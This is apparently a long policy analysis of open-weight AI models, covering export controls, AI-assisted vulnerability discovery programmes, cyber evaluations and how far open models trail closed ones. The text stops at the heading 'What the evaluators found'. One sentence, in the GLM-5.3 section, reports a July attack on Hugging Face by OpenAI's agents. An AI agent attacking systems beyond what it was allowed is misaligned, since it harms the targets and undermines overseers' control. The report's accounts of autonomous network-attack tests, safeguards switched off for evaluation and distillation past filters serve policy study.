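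A closed model built on an open one came under the rule only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the total includes the extra training, 25% of it is a third of the original training, the same proportion as in the EU's guidelines on modified models.

The category also covered closed models that foreign companies had trained on controlled American chips. Such a company could have escaped the restriction by publishing the model's weights. It would have had fewer obligations after giving up control of its model, as under the American safety review that MacCarthy criticised.

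Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but BIS abandoned it that month, so it had little chance to work. In August, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing the Biden-era controls on models, although it had just restricted Anthropic's models by letter. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, presumably including the category for weights.

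Another government could try something similar, as China has with its draft export controls, but countries would find it hard to act together. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, the way international export-control standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation. A licence requirement in one country has little effect if a developer can publish the same weights from another.

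### Which chokepoints remain

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be something essential that only a few suppliers can provide. Published weights no longer qualify, because anyone with a copy can share it. Large numbers of advanced chips qualify for now, as do the data centres that hold them. Hosting is a weaker chokepoint, because many companies offer it and a customer needs only one.

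Even the stronger chokepoints become less effective as models shrink. Suppose the memory needed for a given ability halves every year. The 525 gigabytes in the 4-bit example would fall to about 131 after two years, which fits on a single H200, and to about 16 after five years, which fits on a good laptop. This rate is an assumption, but a slower one would only delay the problem. Small models are still clearly weaker than the best large ones, so chip controls continue to matter longer for the newest abilities than for older ones.

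Tang and Tran report that American data centres are already retiring H200s, the chips that Washington was deciding whether to sell to China. Some of these may be resold at lower prices. Once someone owns a suitable machine, regulators have no further sale to license and no host to question.

American rules can apply to American chips in data centres abroad, which gives the United States some control over foreign hosts, but much less over a Chinese host that uses Chinese chips. Tang and Tran also warn that closing one route can push people towards another. If renting chips becomes difficult, a company may buy its own or turn to smugglers, and if American cloud services demand more information, customers may switch to foreign ones. According to Just Security, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers everywhere can adapt published models.

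Delaying training is a reasonable aim because it gives defenders more time to adapt. Chip controls are among the few instruments that can delay a developer in another country.

For existing models, the controls mainly limit scale. If an attack takes five million tokens per target, attacking 100,000 targets takes about 580 days on one server that produces 10,000 tokens a second. To finish in a week, an attacker would need about 83 servers. That is below the November threshold, and the rule wouldn't apply to most criminals anyway. But a cloud company that knows its customers would have good reason to ask what the servers were for.

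Limits on scale therefore offer some protection against mass fraud and automated hacking, where the harm grows with the number of attempts. They offer very little against someone who needs a model's help to build one biological weapon or attack one hospital. If that person rents a server, customer checks may leave a payment record that helps the police afterwards, but there may be no record if they own the server.

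## The case for making targets harder to attack

Chip and hosting controls do little to stop a single attacker with one server, so supporters of stronger defences conclude that restrictions mostly gain time, which governments and companies should use to make attacks fail. A 2026 Lawfare piece argued that policymakers should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

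### Adapting to a model that already exists

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that affect which AI abilities exist and who can use them from adaptation, which means reducing the harm those abilities do. The same distinction exists in climate policy, between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to sensitive files. The company has several defences that don't depend on which model wrote the emails. It can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the files, so that most of the emails achieve nothing. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, which makes stolen files less useful.

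Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule for everyone who can build a model of a given ability would eventually apply to individuals. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model that can't discuss virology can't help a virology student. Bernardi and colleagues still present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Three of the five worked at GovAI, which a year earlier had published Seger and colleagues' case for withholding some models.

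### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument about cost in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks governments can keep track of the most advanced models because building them takes enormous computing clusters, but a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because the soil contains traces of it.

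Her alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a leading model showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new closed model can write working attacks on web browsers. It keeps the model from the public but gives it to the browser makers, who use it to find and fix flaws. Some months later, another laboratory publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers can now use that model, but the browser makers have already fixed many of the flaws.

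The browser makers get this head start only because someone controls access to the first model. The strategy therefore also depends on controlling deployment, though only for a while. If the first model with the new ability were open-weight, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

Toner thinks that delaying open releases somewhat and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier would both lengthen the buffer. She therefore supports some of the same restrictions as people who want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. Her argument doesn't cover AI that escapes human control.

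### Half the weaknesses every two months

Suppose defenders repair half the remaining weaknesses in their systems every two months. The share left after t months is

(1/2)^(t/2)

If defenders repair half of the remaining weaknesses every two months, 250 of 1,000 remain after four months and 125 after six. Four months is a realistic estimate of the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up, since CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a closed model about four months older. Two more months of delay would halve the number again, but only if defenders kept making repairs.

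The calculation leaves out the new weaknesses that programmers introduce whenever they write code. If they add 100 every two months, 300 weaknesses remain after six months instead of 125. The total never falls below 200, because at that point defenders repair 100 every two months while programmers add another 100.

Better models also uncover old weaknesses that nobody knew about. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing an Anthropic model in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

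Some systems never get updated. If a tenth of the original 1,000 weaknesses are in such systems, those 100 are still there after six months, along with about 112 of the rest. Companies often stay on old software because upgrading may break something that works. IBM and Red Hat sell a partial remedy called Lightwell, which rewrites repairs to fit the old versions customers still run. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws. Companies that aren't customers have to wait for the public repair.

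Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. They may then have weeks to use it before all systems are repaired. The main project behind Linux, the operating system on many servers, published a four-line repair for one flaw in mid-October 2026. Two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature, and saw scans that seemed to target this flaw. Hackaday reported no known mass attacks at the time.

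An attacker also needs only one weakness that works. If a target has 125 weaknesses, and each has an independent 2% chance of letting a particular attacker in, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With ten weaknesses, the chance is 18%. Repairing most of the weaknesses may therefore do little to protect a single target until very few remain.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

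Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers of such software, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but repairs also take time. Someone has to reproduce each flaw and check whether a repair already exists, and then a maintainer has to design one, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Businesses that repair their own code can move faster, and users of Anthropic's scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

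By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were serious, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, with only 33 organisations supplying data. If each patch repaired one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had been repaired. Even if every patch went to a serious flaw, only 28% of the serious ones had been repaired. The partners found their flaws by the end of July, so at the rate in the worked example they would have repaired more than half by October.

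Outside figures for open-source software look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that findings in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 26,153 to 37,966 between 8 September and 2 November, while those marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. According to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), maintainers began that period with 2,096 reported findings that had no confirmed repair. Halving that backlog would have taken more than 1,000 repairs. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since Anthropic's own dashboard already showed 421 in September. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject.

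Many of the reports weren't very useful. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Every false alarm takes time from the people who have to make the repairs.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic follows the usual practice of giving maintainers 90 days before it discloses a flaw. This is a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but it makes the programme hard to judge from outside.

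VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. The others may have been fixed in time, or they may never have been much use to attackers.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August 2026. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer filters, and Red adds models trained for security work. On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it classes as "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

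OpenAI had used the model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Hackaday reports that an October run produced 2,300 possible flaws, of which OpenAI reproduced about 1,700. It had working attacks for 948 of them, each letting somebody with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per working attack. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, attackers may be able to do the same for a similar price, though they wouldn't need as many working attacks.

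OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other repairs, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The news site CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, which seems inconsistent with that account. Proposed patches should help with the shortage of repair work that held back Glasswing, but maintainers still have to check each one.

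### Defenders who don't get access

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Results in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lend this some support. In an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or building an attack from several flaws, the specialised model on the Red tier completed 95%, while the general model completed 2% on Blue and 1.5% for ordinary customers.

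Anthropic's programme, which absorbed Glasswing in October, has a similar gap. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 through 50 runs of a test of multistage attacks. With the Defense tier's safeguards, filters blocked 46 runs at some point and the other four succeeded. With the Red Team tier's safeguards, filters blocked none and 34 succeeded. Individual researchers can't apply for the Red Team tier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

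These tests measure offensive work, and Anthropic's public models can still review code and repair known flaws. But a defender may need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and curl's maintainers would presumably have preferred such proof. So the complaint seems fair for independent researchers and small security firms, though large companies with Red access are probably better equipped than most attackers.

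Wider access would help more defenders, but it would also make it easier for attackers to gain access with a false identity or stolen account. The case for taking that risk gets stronger as open-weight models catch up, because a refusal then mostly affects people who follow the rules. Early access gives defenders less time when the model is open-weight than when it is closed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of testing with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the repair rate in the example, about 85% of weaknesses would remain after two weeks, although defenders had already had some warning from earlier closed models.

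### Biology takes longer

A software company can write a repair once and send it to millions of computers within hours. Protecting people from a virus takes longer, because researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health services have to give it to people one by one. If a set of medical defences takes five years to build, a four-month buffer covers less than 7% of that time.

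Preparation for biological attacks therefore has to begin long before an open-weight model can help with one. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens. The Massachusetts trial didn't establish this for models from mid-2025, so she may have been early. If she was, there is more time to prepare, but preparation still shouldn't be delayed.

Her suggestions include vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. She presents them as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

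DNA synthesis screening works before anyone has made a pathogen. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The company can do this without knowing whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included rules on such screening.

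Screening has some of the same weaknesses as limits on publication. An attacker may need only one supplier that doesn't screen, and could also split an order between several companies or buy a machine that makes DNA. But DNA is a physical product that someone has to make and deliver, so each attacker needs a new supply, while a model's weights need to be published only once.

### What works against any model, and who pays

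Glasswing and Daybreak depend on closed models, but the repairs they produce protect against every attacker who relied on those flaws. Anthropic also recommends secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs, because these don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. If such measures cut the chance of a break-in through any one weakness from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of a break-in through at least one of 125 weaknesses would fall from 92% to 22%. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest spare equipment and rapid repair plans, which limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

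Making targets harder to attack costs money, and the people who benefit often have little reason to pay. Suppose a repair to a shared piece of software costs $50,000 and saves 1,000 companies $500 each. The repair is worth ten times its cost, but no single company would pay for it.

AI companies now pay for some of this work. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It also searches open-source software for flaws without charge. Anthropic supports a foundation that helps maintainers deal with bug reports. But these companies also sell the models that defenders use, and they can end their support at any time.

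DNA suppliers can pass the cost of screening on to customers, but a supplier that doesn't screen can charge less, so a law covering all suppliers would work better than a voluntary scheme. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring will mostly need public money. Özcan and colleagues want governments to invest in resilience alongside a system that lets developers publish more capable models as they show that those models are safe.

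Developers who publish weights, such as Z.ai, don't have to contribute to any of these defences, while a hospital on another continent has to pay for the staff and software to protect itself.

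## How far open models trail closed ones

That hospital's time to prepare depends on the open-closed lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed model can already do. Until an open model catches up, the newest abilities exist only behind a deployment gate, so gate-dependent rules still cover them. If defenders repair half of the remaining weaknesses every two months, as in the earlier example, a quarter of the weaknesses remain after a four-month lag and about 9% after a seven-month lag. Estimates of the lag from 2026 range from two to eight months.

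### The measurements

The broadest figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had scored no higher. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

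That test was lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. If they had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index for hacking to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

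CAISI, the American testing centre, borrows a method from exam boards. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, on cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

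The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many kinds of ability, but its study of how far open models trail closed ones, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers only hacking. The study puts the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

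| Date | Source | Open-weight model | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| 29 May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
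| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General and cyber benchmarks | No lag stated; similar to closed models about 6 months older overall and 4 months older on cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit writing and one simulated network | No lag stated; well below the best closed models |
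| 16 October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo | Days since a closed model reached the same score | 93 and 177 days |

### Why the answers differ

Evaluators disagree about the lag partly because they measure it differently. CAISI and UK AISI name an older closed model that the open one resembles, while Epoch AI looks for when a closed model first scored higher than the open one, which tends to give a shorter lag. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026. It was eight and a half months behind GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0, but five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November and scored 153.5.

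The lag also grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Release-day announcements therefore report the lag at its smallest.

The choice of tests probably matters more. V4 Pro trailed closed models by about two months in DeepSeek's own results and by eight in CAISI's. On three public sets of mathematics problems, it scored 96% or 97%, within about three points of GPT-5.5, then a leading closed model. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, V4 Pro scored 46%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

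CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report. A developer can also train a model, perhaps unintentionally, on material that resembles a public test, which can raise the model's score more than its ability.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models varied similarly. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks, matched that of a closed model 3.4 months older. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8.

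*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single fixed set of benchmarks should be used to judge all models. On an old test, open and closed models may both score nearly 100%, which makes the lag seem to disappear. On a very hard new test, the older models all score close to zero, so their ranking is mostly noise.

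Open models also lag further behind on long tasks. UK AISI has 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older at every level of difficulty. UK AISI also has "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, about where the older Opus 4.5 had, so its lag was almost seven months instead of four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

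UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to do the next step or because it couldn't keep track of a long plan. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark suggests that open models sometimes lack the best closed models' ability to generalise. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but other results also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which developers presumably don't train for much.

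The choice of release date also affects the estimated lag, though by less. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For rules that depend on controlling deployment, the lag should be measured to the date the weights are published, because until then Moonshot could still refuse customers. Eleven days matter little in a seven-month lag but are noticeable in a two-month one.

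A more serious problem is that closed developers don't release everything they have. Edwards and Emberson could include only models with enough public results, so they say their figure probably understates the real lag. But an unreleased model gives defenders such as hospitals extra time to make repairs only if they can use it. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview while the public didn't, so their head start was longer than the public lag suggests.

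### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

The joint test of Kimi K3 is unusual because the institutes published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored lower than the best closed models but higher than GLM-5.2.

On ExploitBench, the test that uses known flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

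(In its own assessment two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. Differences of two or three points between tests therefore mean little.)

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. That conclusion doesn't extend to a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

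Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. To test the American models' full capabilities, the institutes had switched off their filters and similar safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. As with gpt-oss and o3, the lag may therefore be shorter in practice for someone who wants to misuse a model than the measured lag.

The institutes did not state the lag in months, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

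### The cost of an attempt

An attacker with a weaker model can try more often if each attempt is cheap. UK AISI gives these costs at the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One run on The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | One short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
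| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The second column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with V4 Pro. UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

One run with Opus costs as much as 71 runs with V4 Pro. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated attack is one in ten, and attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, and on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders. More attempts also don't help with a step that a model never manages, such as arbitrary code execution for Kimi K3.

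The price advantage is less pronounced against newer, smaller closed models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### What sets the lag

Developers need a great deal of computing power to reach the frontier, but they seem to need less to follow. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 against 150.0. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, the follower got close with much less. (Kimi K2.5 is also below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.)

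A laboratory that follows others can use less computing power because research spreads. Once one laboratory has shown that a method works, others know what to try and can avoid many failed experiments. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a more direct way for open developers to follow closed ones. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also said that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 was better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced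 requests for attacks, so Moonshot would have been able to collect few good examples of them.

That is possible, but a laboratory that had trained its model less on hacking would get the same result. The dates also limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Customers could use it from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left less than three weeks of access, probably too little to affect more than the last stage of training. That stage can still matter a lot, because fine-tuning can work with very few examples.

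Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation is behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Uren expected the administration to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, but listing wouldn't stop a laboratory from querying a closed model through somebody else's account. The closed developer's own checks therefore matter more for preventing distillation, and they help to determine how soon open models catch up. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material.

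The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed model GPT-5 two days later. They scored 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch's index. Because both came from one company in the same week, the nine-point gap can't reflect different access to chips or research. Alibaba has kept its newest flagship closed, and China's draft export controls may encourage others to do the same.

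Most leading publishers of open models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is now largely a lag between China and the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. If a leading American company published the weights of its best model, the open-closed lag would immediately fall to zero, even if Chinese laboratories had made no progress.

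### How the gap can grow while the lag stays the same

How much better closed models are depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A four-month lag amounts to 4.7 points at the faster rate and 2 points at the slower one.

The same calculation suggests that Epoch's four-month figure understates the lag. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise 8 points, which is close to the lags estimated for hacking.

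Even if open models trail closed ones by a constant amount of time, the difference in the length of tasks they can complete can grow. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated from tests up to 2025 that the length of hacking task a model can complete unaided doubles at least every eight months. If it doubles every eight months and open models always trail by eight months, then when closed models can handle a task that takes a person two hours, open models can handle a one-hour task. Two years later, closed models can handle 16-hour tasks and open models eight-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from one hour to eight. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean open models could handle tasks only a quarter as long as closed models could.

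The gap between open and closed models may have widened in the second half of 2026. In June, yaroslavvb recorded scores of 51 for GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. In November, Tom's Hardware reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, which doubled the gap from 9 points to 18. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index between those dates, and Chinese models did rather worse on the tests it added, so some of the increase comes from the new tests.

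A growing gap between open and closed models protects some targets more than others. It helps a browser maker, because only the best models can turn the hardest flaws into working attacks. It does little for a small business with an unprotected network, because breaking in doesn't require the best model available.

### Signs of a changing lag

Predicting the lag between open and closed models by extending a trend line is risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind closed models.

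The joint tests are a more useful sign. If an open-weight model achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, or completed The Last Ones six or seven times out of ten, it would match the best closed models of July 2026 on the tasks where open models were weakest. The case for giving more defenders full access to closed models would then be much stronger. If open models keep failing at those tasks while closed ones improve, the filters on closed models will still block capabilities that attackers can't get by downloading an open model.

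A developer's decision to publish weights can change the lag between open and closed models faster than training can. Meta intended to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and one such decision by a company near the frontier could remove months of preparation time at once. Regulators would get more warning by asking developers what they plan to publish than by following any index of the lag.

Other evidence suggests a longer lag. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware speculates that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months if distillation also gets harder. However, DeepSeek is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips by moving to Huawei's. A nine-month lag would still be valuable because, at the repair rate above, only about 4% of the original weaknesses would remain by the end of it. Testing and monitoring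 of closed models would also cover the most dangerous abilities for most of a year.

The lag can also shrink without open models becoming dangerous any sooner, as it would if closed developers paused for three months while open ones carried on. Regulators therefore need to track what open models can do as well as how far behind they are.

The size of the models that catch up also matters, because checks on cloud customers do little to control an ability once a small model has it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year or less.

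## What happened after GLM-5.3 was published

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the end of August 2026. The model is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, although it has 320 billion parameters rather than 753 billion. At 16 bits per weight it takes up 640 gigabytes and fits on one standard eight-chip server, and at 4 bits it needs only two chips. It was the first downloadable model whose hacking abilities came close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Some people had predicted a disaster if criminals got hold of such a model, while others expected a manageable increase in attacks. The months since its release have produced some evidence on these predictions.

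### Two weeks of testing before release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai had deliberately trained these abilities by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

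Selected security partners tried the model first. KrASIA reported that Z.ai would initially limit the most sensitive functions to those partners and to verified users. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

Z.ai wrote in its announcement that these abilities help defenders but also create "clear dual-use risks", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, expected the model's low cost to help defenders. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what typical attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI sells AI for defending against such attacks.

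Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Its result on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome, is harder to compare with others' results because, according to the model's page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai ran three revisions of each task and counted every ability the model showed in any of them. This can give a higher score than averaging the three.

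### What the evaluators found

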